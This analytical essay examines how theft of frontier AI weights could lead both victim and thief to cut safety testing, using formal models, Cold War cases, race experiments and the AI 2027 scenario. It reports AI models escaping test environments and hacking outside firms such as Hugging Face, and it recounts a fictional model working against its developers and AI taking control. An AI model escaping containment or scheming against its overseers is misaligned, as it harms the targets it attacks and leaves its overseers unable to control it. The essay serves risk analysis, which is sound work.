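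The companies also had a strong reason for caution unrelated to Chinese competitors. In the weeks before August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported that their models had escaped from test environments. Some of the models then hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident as one of two developments behind its August measures. A developer whose model has just broken into another company knows much more about the danger than the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' game, who choose their safety level once and never see a near miss.

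### The hydrogen bomb decision of 1950

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos during the Second World War and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The US government learned of his confession in early 1950, around the time it committed to building the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. Judging by the dates, that commitment could only partly have been a response to the confession.

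| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 23 September 1949 | President Truman announces the Soviet test |
| 30 October 1949 | The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers recommend against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb |
| 24 January 1950 | Fuchs confesses to a British interrogator |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman announces that work on the hydrogen bomb will go ahead |
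| 2 February 1950 | British police arrest Fuchs |
| 10 March 1950 | Truman approves a more urgent programme, with preparations for production |
| 1 November 1952 | The United States tests its first full-scale hydrogen device |

Fuchs confessed a week before Truman announced his decision on the hydrogen bomb, but by most accounts Truman heard about the confession only afterwards. The FBI had suspected Fuchs since the previous autumn, so a few officials may have known earlier that something was wrong. The Soviet test had started the argument over the hydrogen bomb about four months before the announcement. People at the final meeting recalled that Truman asked whether the Soviets could build such a bomb, heard that they could, and decided within minutes.

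Espionage had still helped Soviet scientists build their atomic bomb sooner, perhaps by a year or two. The American government reacted to that bomb before it knew how much the theft had contributed. Similarly, if a rival steals an AI developer's weights and suddenly produces an equally good model, the developer may respond to its lost lead by cutting its testing, without ever learning of the theft.

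The confession could have had more influence on the March decision. Fuchs had attended a 1946 conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos, and Pentagon officials worried that Soviet scientists might already be ahead. But Truman had already ordered the work to continue, and some officials and members of Congress had wanted an all-out effort since the autumn, so the confession can explain only some of the extra urgency. Urgency was also not enough without a workable design. The design Fuchs knew about did not work, and Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam did not find the basis of one that did until 1951.

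The case resembles the theft of a frontier model in that a state lost its lead in a dangerous technology and then learned about a spy. But Fuchs supplied knowledge, and the Soviet Union still needed years of work, factories and uranium to turn it into a bomb. A thief with a model's weights and enough chips could use the model at once. The American response was also about whether to build a weapon at all, which is closer to pacing than to safety testing. Two of the scientific advisers, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, had proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. Truman went ahead with the bomb without trying this, probably before he knew about Fuchs.

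### What could have caused the changes

The cases from 2026 rule out the simplest version of the theory, in which a developer always releases sooner and tests less when a rival catches up. But they don't show that developers felt no pressure to do so. OpenAI might have wanted to launch GPT-6.1 quickly because of K3, then cancelled the launch because the test results were so bad. It might also have cancelled just as readily without a rival. The cancellation alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

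The public record probably makes developers look more careful than they are, because companies can get credit for announcing a delay but don't announce cuts to testing. The reports of shortened testing at OpenAI depended on people willing to talk to journalists. A developer could also run fewer tests without changing its release date, and an outsider who followed only the dates would see no change.

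Testing records would be better evidence. If several developers disclosed how many days of testing and rounds of repair each model received, researchers could compare the models being tested when R1 or K3 appeared with earlier ones. If those numbers fell only at the developers whose lead shrank most, that would suggest competition was the cause. A similar drop everywhere might only mean that automated testing had improved.

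Even such records would describe smaller losses than a theft could cause. Distillers copied only part of what American models could do, and American developers were still some months ahead after K3. A thief who could immediately run a stolen copy of the best unreleased model might erase a lead overnight. No case since 2025 has tested how a developer would behave after such a loss.

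## Why the thief may hurry to use the stolen model

A stolen model starts losing value as soon as the thief copies it, because newer models come out, defenders repair the software flaws it could have exploited, and the victim has more chances to notice the theft. The model would be less valuable after three months of safety testing, so the thief has a reason to test less. There is no public record of what any thief did after stealing a frontier model, so the argument that thieves face this pressure relies on formal models, measurements of how fast AI improves, and the history of cyberattacks.

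### "Use it or lose it"

The idea comes from nuclear strategy. During the Cold War, strategists worried about missiles and bombers that an enemy could destroy on the ground. A government that expected an attack might use these weapons early, even if it would have preferred to wait, because it might otherwise lose them. Submarines eased this pressure because an enemy couldn't be sure of finding them all.

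In cyber conflict, a weapon can become useless without anyone attacking its owner. Many intrusions rely on a zero-day exploit, which takes advantage of a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. If the maker finds and fixes the flaw, the exploit stops working.

A stolen model resembles an exploit more than a missile, but only loosely. The thief usually keeps its copy whatever the victim does, and running the model doesn't use it up, but the thief gradually loses the advantage the model gave it. A stolen model's shelf life is how long it keeps most of its value to the thief, which depends on what the thief wants it for.

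### What shortens the shelf life

A thief that wants to win customers loses some of its advantage whenever a competitor, including the victim, releases a better model. A thief that only wants an ability it couldn't otherwise have keeps its advantage until anyone can download a model with the same ability. A criminal group, for example, has little reason to hide and run a stolen model if a free one is just as good.

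A thief who wants the model for hacking has another reason to hurry, because defenders can repair the flaws it would exploit. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview early with defenders, which gave them time to repair their software before attackers had a comparable model. If someone had stolen the model at its launch, each repair would have left the thief with less to exploit.

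Software flaws used to stay secret for a long time after someone found them. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, cite research on hundreds of flaws in Chrome and Firefox, of which other people independently rediscovered only about 3–5% in three years. The rate would probably be higher for flaws found by a stolen model, because the victim can run its own copy on the same software, and the two copies will probably find many of the same flaws.

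Repairs protect some targets sooner than others. Another study that Axelrod and Iliev cite found that about 30% of disclosed flaws still had no patch after a month. In one scenario from ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, which imagines a Chinese model as capable as Mythos, Chinese security services avoid well-defended American targets and go after Paraguay and European chip suppliers instead. A model stolen for hacking could therefore be nearly useless against one target and still work against another.

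The victim may also discover the theft. It could then warn likely targets and change the safeguards on its own service, so that tricks the thief practised on the stolen copy stop working. The victim's government could restrict the thief's supply of chips, impose sanctions or threaten to sabotage the thief's AI programme. The average zero-day attack lasted 312 days, according to research that Axelrod and Iliev cite, so a thief might have most of a year before anyone noticed. But it can't count on that, so it would want to collect the main benefits early.

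### How far followers trail and how fast the frontier moves

The gap between leading and following models gives a rough idea of how long a stolen model would keep its lead. The research group Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it found that the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points, similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate comparison that began in 2023, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

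If open models trail the best closed ones by four months, a thief who stole the best closed model on its release day would have about four months before anyone could download one as good. Stealing it two months before release would give the thief about six months.

Estimates of the gap in months depend heavily on the method. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that scores jump with each new release, so a follower's score rarely matches a leader's exactly. Epoch AI gives the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored slightly higher, and GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier, scored slightly lower. Comparing K2.6 with Gemini 3 Pro understates the gap, and comparing it with GPT-5 overstates it. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to the scores of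 both countries' models.

Other measures express the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the American advantage at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous 12 months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, reports that it was around 3% by October.

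A small percentage gap between AI companies' ratings can be misleading. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic had a rating of 1,503 points and Alibaba 1,449, a difference of less than 4%. Under the standard formula for such ratings, people comparing the two companies' answers would prefer Anthropic's about 58% of the time. Neither number measures how many months Alibaba would need to catch up, or how the models compare at hacking.

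The gap can also widen again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. A stolen American model would then stay useful to a Chinese developer for longer.

The faster the newest models improve, the faster a stolen model falls behind them. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, a frontier model that nobody improved would be 8 points behind after about seven months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

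*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, analyses data that OpenAI published on 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new pace, an improvement that used to take a year takes about seven weeks.

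This doesn't mean that stolen models now go out of date seven times as fast, because pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when nearly all its progress came from later training and reasoning. Epoch's index doesn't show the sudden break either, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

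The acceleration may also be temporary. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Epoch's index is a better guide than the loss data to how long a stolen model would stay valuable, because it measures what a thief could do with the model. The loss data are still a reason to think progress could speed up.

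A thief can keep the stolen model from becoming outdated as quickly by training it further. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared downloadable reasoning models built on equally strong pretrained models. Their scores on Epoch's index still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models, because of improvements outside pretraining. If a thief could do the same, its copy would fall behind at roughly half the usual speed. But Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the closed frontier, and the thief would need skilled researchers and spare chips, and would have to retest the model after changing it.

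### How long a hurried thief would test

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how shelf life could affect testing. Suppose the model loses value at a steady rate *d*, so that exp(−*dT*) of its value remains after *T* months of testing. If the thief used the model untested, it would have a serious accident with probability *p*₀. Testing and repairs reduce the probability to

*p* = *p*₀ × exp(−*kT*),

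where *k* is the speed at which testing reduces risk. An accident destroys whatever value the model has left for the thief, perhaps because it exposes the theft. If the thief cares about nothing else, its expected gain is

exp(−*dT*) × (1 − *p*).

A little more testing costs the thief *d* × (1 − *p*) through ageing and gains it *k* × *p* through lower risk, both measured per month and as a share of the remaining value. It stops testing when the two are equal, which gives

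*p* = *d*/(*d* + *k*).

Let *p*₀ be 0.5 and *k* be 0.5 a month. If the model loses half its value every six months, *d* is about 0.116 a month, and the thief tests for 2.0 months and accepts a 19% chance of an accident. If the half-life is three months, *d* doubles, and the thief tests for only 0.9 months and accepts a 32% chance. If the half-life is below about 1.4 months, the thief doesn't test at all.

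An accident could also harm the thief's own networks or citizens. Let *D* be this wider damage, as a multiple of what the model was worth when the thief stole it. The expected gain becomes

exp(−*dT*) × (1 − *p*) − *D* × *p*.

This damage doesn't shrink as the model ages. The best testing time no longer has a simple formula, but a computer can find it.

| Half-life of the model's value | Testing if *D* = 0 | Testing if *D* = 1 | Testing if *D* = 10 |
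|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.1 months | 4.7 months | 8.7 months |
| 6 months | 2.0 months | 3.6 months | 8.1 months |
| 3 months | 0.9 months | 2.5 months | 8.9 months |

When the damage is ten times the model's original value, the thief tests for eight or nine months, whatever the half-life of that value. It tests slightly longer with a half-life of three months than with one of six, because the model is soon worth too little to justify much risk. A short shelf life therefore causes hasty use mainly when the thief ignores most of the potential harm. Unfortunately, much of that harm may fall on other people.

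Testing may reduce the risk more slowly than assumed. With *k* at 0.5, the risk halves every 1.4 months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which halving the risk takes 2.9 months even if a developer devotes all its computing power to safety research. That figure is for the risk of losing control of AI, and Gan fitted it to the AI Futures Project's judgements, so it doesn't measure ordinary testing. But if testing were that slow, a thief that counted only its own loss would test a model with a three-month half-life for about two days.

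### When to use a cyber weapon

The calculation assumes that the thief chooses only how long to test. A thief that wants the model for hacking may also want to save it for when an attack would matter more. Axelrod and Iliev formally modeled this choice for a "cyber resource", their term for any method of exploiting a weakness in a particular target's computers.

Their model has three main parts. Stealth (*S*) is the probability that the resource will still work next year if its owner uses it now. Persistence (*P*) is the probability that it will still work next year if the owner doesn't use it now. The stakes are how much the owner would gain from using it, and they vary from year to year. The owner knows this year's stakes but only how likely different stakes are in future years.

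The best policy is to pick a threshold and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. Let *q* be the chance that they do so in a given year, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the value today of a gain of 1 next year. The resource is then worth

*V* = *qG* / [(1 − *wP*) + *qw*(*P* − *S*)].

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6, and *w* is 0.9. A resource has persistence of 0.8 and stealth of 0.4, and its owner uses it on any roll of 3 or more. Then *q* is 4/6, *G* is 4.5 and the resource is worth about 5.8, slightly more than with any other threshold.

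Lower persistence favours early use. If stealth is always half of persistence, an owner with persistence of 0.1 should use the resource on any roll, while one with persistence of 1 should wait for a roll of at least 4. Higher stealth also favours early use, because the owner can probably use the resource again. At a persistence of 0.8, raising stealth from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 1.

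Waiting is worthwhile when a few events matter far more than the rest, as in international affairs. Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. The owner of an exploit with persistence of 0.8 and stealth of 0.4 should wait for stakes of at least 8, which occur in half of all years. A stolen model with a six-month half-life retains a quarter of its value after a year, which is equivalent to persistence of 0.25. If its stealth is 0.125, the best threshold drops to 2, and the thief should use the model in five years out of six. In this illustration, even a state that would save an ordinary exploit for a crisis has little reason to save a model that loses value this fast.

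Axelrod and Iliev apply their ideas to several real cases, including the Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, and Iran's later attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. Stuxnet relied on four zero-day exploits, and somebody might have found and fixed any of them, so the attackers were under pressure to use the worm soon. It went undetected for 17 months, but the code spread beyond its target, probably to its makers' surprise. The Aramco attack reached 30,000 workstations, and mistakes in the program suggest that the attackers prepared it in a hurry.

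The attack on Aramco is the closer parallel to a thief that cuts its testing, since the hurry seems to have produced a faulty weapon. But Axelrod and Iliev attribute that hurry to high stakes, not to a risk that the weapon would soon stop working. They say Iran wanted to show that it was not passive. They also chose their cases to illustrate their model of timing, so the cases don't test whether attackers generally behave this way.

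In one of their examples, China probably acted too soon. In 2010 it halted exports of rare-earth materials during a dispute with Japan over the captain of a fishing boat. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then invested in other sources, and China could not use the same threat again. A thief could make a similar mistake by revealing a stolen model for a small gain.

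### Private use and open deployment

A thief is most easily caught by using the model openly. If the thief sold access to it, the victim could compare its answers with those of the original. A large hacking campaign might also reveal the theft, if the attackers suddenly found flaws that only the victim's model had been able to find. A thief can avoid most of this risk by running the model on its own computers for its own researchers.

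In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, private research has high stealth, which favours immediate use even when the stakes are low. Selling access and launching conspicuous attacks have low stealth, so a thief has more reason to delay them. A thief that followed this logic would start private research at once and hold back the uses that might expose it, but not for long, because the model would still be going out of date.

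Private research could also be worth more than selling access, because better research would help the thief build its next model. METR (2026) cites two estimates of how much AI multiplies researchers' productivity, both based on the researchers' own reports. The estimate in Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview is about four times, and the one in a METR study is about two times. Both come with strong warnings about how to interpret them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also puts the recent speed-up at about two times, and thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit the speed-up later. A thief with few chips would probably reach that limit sooner than the victim.

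These estimates compare work with AI to work without it. A thief that already has good models would gain only the stolen model's advantage over them.

A thief that keeps the model private still has reason to hurry. Suppose the stolen model at first doubles the speed of the thief's research, and the extra speed then fades with a half-life of six months. If the thief started using the model at once, it would eventually gain 8.7 months of extra progress. If it tested the model for two months first, it would gain 6.9 months. A thief may accept that loss of 1.8 months, but only if it takes accidents seriously.

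Keeping the model private also doesn't make it safe. Several developers' own models escaped from test environments in 2026, and a thief would know less about the model than those developers knew about theirs. Gan distinguishes the danger of operating a model, which builds up each month it is in use, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. A thief that used its copy to develop a successor would face both dangers, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice if something went wrong.

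A thief that keeps the model private can still be careful. It can begin with low-risk work on isolated computers while it tests the model for riskier tasks. The pressure to skip testing is greatest for uses that need broad access to networks or the public, because the thief can't benefit from them until testing is done.

### States, companies and criminal groups

A state has the strongest reasons for secrecy and the widest choice of uses. It can give the model to its intelligence services without needing to earn money from it. It also has citizens and infrastructure to protect, so it should take more of the possible damage into account and test the model for longer. That may not hold if the people who control the model aren't held responsible for the damage, as might be the case in an intelligence service that hacks foreign targets.

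ChinaTalk's scenarios give some idea of how this could work, although they concern a model that a Chinese company builds, not a stolen one. In one scenario, the state keeps the full model and lets the company release a weakened version. Four contributors put the chance of secret state control at between 10% and 45%. The contributor who gave the highest estimate notes that outsiders don't know how much computing power China has, which would make such a model fairly easy to hide.

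In another scenario, ministries and important state companies receive the model first, and officials keep evaluating it because nobody wants responsibility for a release that goes wrong. Such bureaucratic caution could counteract the pressure to hurry. But while it delays the public release, the state security ministry is already using the model to look for flaws to exploit abroad.

A company needs revenue, so its deadline depends on what competitors sell. In the same scenario, Chinese businesses get broad access only months later. By then, other Chinese developers have built roughly similar models, and the original developer has lost much of its commercial advantage. A company that stole a model would also have to hide where it came from. It could distil the model and sell the result under its own name. This would take time, but much of it would go into disguising the model rather than making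 it safe.

A company also has more to lose from a public accident than a secret government programme does. Customers might leave, and an investigation might uncover the theft. That should make the company test the model for longer, unless it is so far behind its competitors that it would rather take the risk.

Criminal groups have the least reason to wait. Axelrod and Iliev point out that criminals who live off stolen credit card details face about the same stakes every day, so their best policy is to use a cyber resource as soon and for as long as possible. A criminal group also bears little of the harm it causes to others, which puts it near the *D* = 0 column of the table. Lack of hardware may hold it back, since a model with more than a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) needs racks of specialised computers. A group without them could sell the weights or demand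 a ransom from the victim. It wouldn't need to test the model to do either, and the price buyers would pay would probably fall every month.

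## How the two pressures feed each other

After a theft, both sides may test less, the victim because it has lost its lead and the thief because the stolen model is going out of date. Each side's haste can also increase the other's. If the victim releases its next model sooner, the thief has less time to benefit from its copy. If the thief then uses the copy sooner, the victim sees its fear confirmed and has more reason to hurry.

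No one has observed this loop after a real theft of frontier weights. The evidence comes from formal models, an experiment with human players, a version of that experiment with language models, a fictional scenario and a series of role-playing games.

### How haste passes from one side to the other

If the victim drops eight weeks of testing, its next model comes out eight weeks earlier and the thief loses eight weeks of its advantage. If the victim keeps using the shorter tests, later models also come out eight weeks earlier than planned, but the time between releases stays the same. The frontier advances faster only if the victim also moves researchers or chips from safety work to building new models.

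How much the thief then cuts its testing depends on whose losses it counts. In the earlier illustration, if the half-life of the model's value falls from six months to five, a thief that counts only its own losses tests for 1.7 months instead of 2.0, about nine days less. A thief that also counts much larger damage to others would hardly change its testing, and the loop would stop there.

The loop also requires the victim to notice what the thief is doing, so it is more likely when the thief is a company that sells access to the model than when it is an intelligence service that keeps the model secret. Even a victim that notices may try to obstruct the thief instead of hurrying, as American developers and their government did with distillation.

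### A worked example

Suppose the victim would cut its testing by four weeks because it has lost its lead, even if the thief didn't cut its own. The thief would also cut four weeks, because the stolen model is ageing. Each side then responds to any cut by the other with a further cut half as large. After the initial four weeks, each side cuts two more weeks, then one more, then half a week, and so on. The total approaches eight weeks each, twice what either side would have cut alone. The numbers are illustrative.

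To write this generally, let *x* be the victim's total cut and *y* the thief's. Let *x*₀ and *y*₀ be the cuts each would make on its own account, *a* the share of the thief's cut that the victim matches, and *b* the share of the victim's cut that the thief matches. Then

*x* = *x*₀ + *ay* and *y* = *y*₀ + *bx*.

Putting the second equation into the first gives

*x* = (*x*₀ + *ay*₀) / (1 − *ab*).

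If the victim cuts one extra week, the thief cuts *b* more weeks, and the victim responds by cutting another *ab* weeks. As long as the product *ab* is below 1, each round of cuts is smaller than the one before, and the total levels off. The table shows where it levels off if both sides start with four weeks and react equally strongly.

| Share of the other's cut that each side matches | Final cut on each side |
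|---|---|
| 0 | 4 weeks |
| 0.25 | 5.3 weeks |
| 0.5 | 8 weeks |
| 0.75 | 16 weeks |
| 0.9 | 40 weeks |
| 1 | No limit |

When *ab* reaches 1, the cuts keep growing until testing hits a floor, such as a legal minimum or no testing at all. For example, two sides might start with 20-week testing programmes, have a floor of four weeks and match each other week for week. Each side's total cut would then be four weeks after the first round, eight after the second and 12 after the third, and testing would hit the floor in the fourth.

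Because *a* and *b* are multiplied, the cuts can level off even if only one side reacts weakly. If the victim matches the thief's cuts week for week but the thief matches only a quarter of the victim's, the victim's cut settles at 10.7 weeks. If the thief doesn't react at all, the victim's cut settles at eight weeks.

The loop also takes time. If each side reconsiders its testing only when it releases a model, and releases come every three months, four rounds take nine months. By then the stolen model could have lost much of its value. But the two sides don't have to wait for each other. A victim that expects the thief to react may cut the full eight weeks from its testing at once.

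### An experiment with human players

The most direct evidence on whether people react this way comes from a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people recruited online to play companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player in front won a prize worth 100 points. The more often the winner had chosen Unsafe, the greater the risk of a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

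Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants and found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Among players who had themselves just chosen Safe, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002), which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

Players also took more risks when they were behind. The paper's title puts this finding first, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the other finding. The coefficient for being one step further ahead was −0.296 (p = 0.048), so each step ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them by about a third. That holds only when both players had just chosen Safe. If a player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimate points slightly the other way. The effect is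 also no longer statistically significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.113).

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in advance, which scientists often do so that they can't later choose ones that fit the data. Their two main predictions were that players would be more careful if the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The effects of the opponent's choice and of position came from exploring the data afterwards, which makes them more likely to be chance patterns. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered, both effects just miss the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057 and p = 0.064). The researchers also warn that the coefficients don't establish cause and effect, because each player's choices depend on everything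 that happened earlier in the game.

If the reaction to opponents is real, it seems too weak to cause a runaway race. An opponent's Unsafe choice raised a player's chance of choosing Unsafe by about 15 percentage points, or about 23 if the player had also just chosen Unsafe. As a rough illustration, that would put *a* and *b* at around 0.15 to 0.23 and their product at 0.02 to 0.05, so each time around the loop would add very little. Reactions in a short online game may be a poor guide to how companies set their testing schedules, but the participants often chose Unsafe without much provocation, and Unsafe had the higher payoff in every round whatever the opponent did.

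Stronger reactions can make a single risky choice recur indefinitely. Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which strategies spread when they earn more. The most successful strategy was to copy the opponent's last choice, after starting Safe when the maximum risk was 90% and Unsafe when it was 60%. If a player who starts Safe meets one who starts Unsafe, the Unsafe choice passes back and forth between them every round indefinitely, as it would in the worked example with *ab* at 1.

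The game also differs from a theft because its players fell behind half a step at a time, while a theft could erase the victim's whole lead overnight. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment can't show how people behave when much of the harm would fall on others.

### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the game. Fernández Domingos and Han were part of the team, so this isn't an independent check of the original study. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

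The models also reacted to different things. Pham and colleagues measured how much each piece of information helped predict a player's next choice. The opponent's last choice accounted for 48% of the predictive value for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on whether it was ahead or behind. Claude Opus 5 nearly always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its opponent was a copy of the same model, so the two made the same choices without needing to react to each other, which made Opus 5 seem to react strongly to its opponent.

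Changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the language model. People's attitudes to risk, measured before they played, were almost unrelated to their choices. If a developer or government asked a language model how to respond to a theft, the advice might therefore depend more on the choice of model and the wording of the request than on what the rival had done.

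It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the game only 22% of the time. The larger models may do better, but the team didn't give them this test.

### What the victim knows

A victim reacts to what it believes, which may differ from what has happened. The table applies the worked example to four situations.

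| Situation | Victim's cut | Rival's cut |
|---|---|---|
| The victim knows of the theft | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| The victim thinks a theft is 50% likely | 3.4 weeks | 5.7 weeks |
| The victim doesn't notice the theft | 0 weeks | 4 weeks |
| The victim is certain of a theft that never happened | 5.3 weeks | 2.7 weeks |

The second row assumes that an unsure victim halves both its initial cut and its reaction to the thief. In the last row, the rival has stolen nothing and has no reason of its own to hurry, but because it is losing ground, it still cuts half as much as the victim does.

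An undetected theft causes the smallest total cut in this illustration, but it may only delay the loop. The victim could discover the theft months later, or notice that its rival has caught up, and the loop would start then. A false alarm can start the loop without any theft, and it may be hard to correct because a rival can't easily prove that it doesn't have a copy of a file.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, examine formally how knowledge of a rival's capability affects safety. They extend Armstrong and colleagues' model so that the side with the better performance (capability minus safety level) no longer always wins but only has a better chance. If two states have performances *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

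exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)],

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that performs better by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 99% if it is 50.

In this model, the effect of revealing both sides' capabilities depends on the gap between them. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little chance of winning and the one ahead can be careful without much risk of losing. Rivals who learn that they are close cut their safety drastically. Averaged over all possible gaps, revealing capabilities makes the race safer unless the race is very decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the average effect reverses when *m* is about 6.

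That average understates the danger of a theft, because discovering one usually means learning that the gap has closed. In the earlier example, a theft raises the chance of disaster from 25% to about 87%. With the same enmity and the same loss of advantage, the newer model gives a rise from 32% to 57% when *m* is 6. When *m* is 2, the risk is about 3% before the theft and falls to zero afterwards, because speed adds too little to the chance of winning to be worth any danger.

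Nobody knows what value of *m* would fit AI development. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one, because developers then know better what their effort will achieve. A race to improve on a stolen model fits that description fairly well. But several AI companies can succeed at once, which makes a small lead less decisive.

Their model also leaves out an undetected theft, in which the thief knows how close the race is while the victim still believes it has a comfortable lead.

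After a theft, both sides are running the model, so the loser of the race can cause a disaster too. Another result is that each side then has less reason to be careful, because precautions slow it down as much as before but remove only part of the danger. In the version of the race where neither side knows its capability, if enmity is 0.8 and both sides affect the risk equally, they choose a safety level 40% lower than if only the winner affected the risk.

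Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with Cold War cases, three of which resemble situations that a theft could create:

- A false alarm: in the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Soviet boasts encouraged this belief. By 1961 the United States had learned that it had 40 such missiles and the Soviets had four.
- A hidden advance: South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. It set off no race with rivals.
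- A rival revealed to be close: the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 surprised American leaders, who had not treated their own satellite programme as urgent. An American attempt to launch a satellite in December failed, and another succeeded in January.

The missile case suggests that a race can continue after the alarm that started it turns out to be false. The United States had more than 1,000 of the missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after it knew it was ahead. Other motives may explain that, and the researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, not to test it. The United States did have doubts about South Africa's programme and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to the country, which is another example of a government obstructing a suspected rival.

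### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes the theft of a frontier model's weights and its consequences. In the scenario, the leading American company is called OpenBrain, and its model Agent-2 triples the speed of its algorithmic research. In February 2027, Chinese spies and hackers copy Agent-2's weights in less than two hours and pass them to DeepCent, China's leading developer. OpenBrain's monitoring detects the transfer, so the company knows about the theft almost at once.

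The pressure on the thief to hurry begins before the theft. Chinese leaders think they will probably get only one chance, because OpenBrain will improve its security afterwards. In 2026 they consider stealing the older Agent-1 immediately, since they could lose access altogether by waiting for a better model, but they decide to wait.

The American government immediately adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do no serious damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. The American response has little to do with testing, and OpenBrain has no public release to bring forward because it had already decided to keep Agent-2 for its own research.

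The theft helps shorten the American lead, which later affects a decision about safety. DeepCent is about six months behind in 2026 but only two by August 2027, partly because it has the stolen model. In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against them, and the safety team wants to stop using it. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it with quick fixes. One of the main arguments for continuing is that a slowdown would sacrifice the American lead. The fixes don't work, and AI systems eventually take control.

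This is the victim's half of the loop, in which a theft in February contributes to a reckless decision in October. The thief's half is mostly missing. DeepCent hurries to get the stolen model running, but by August it has tested, deployed and further trained the model. It moves at half OpenBrain's pace because it has fewer chips, and skipping tests would not change that. When OpenBrain pulls further ahead in November, China offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the United States refuses because it is winning. The victim's speed makes the thief want to slow down, whereas in the loop it would make the thief speed up.

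The scenario shows what its authors found plausible, and they also wrote an ending in which OpenBrain slows down. The close vote is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how likely a real committee would be to make the same decision.

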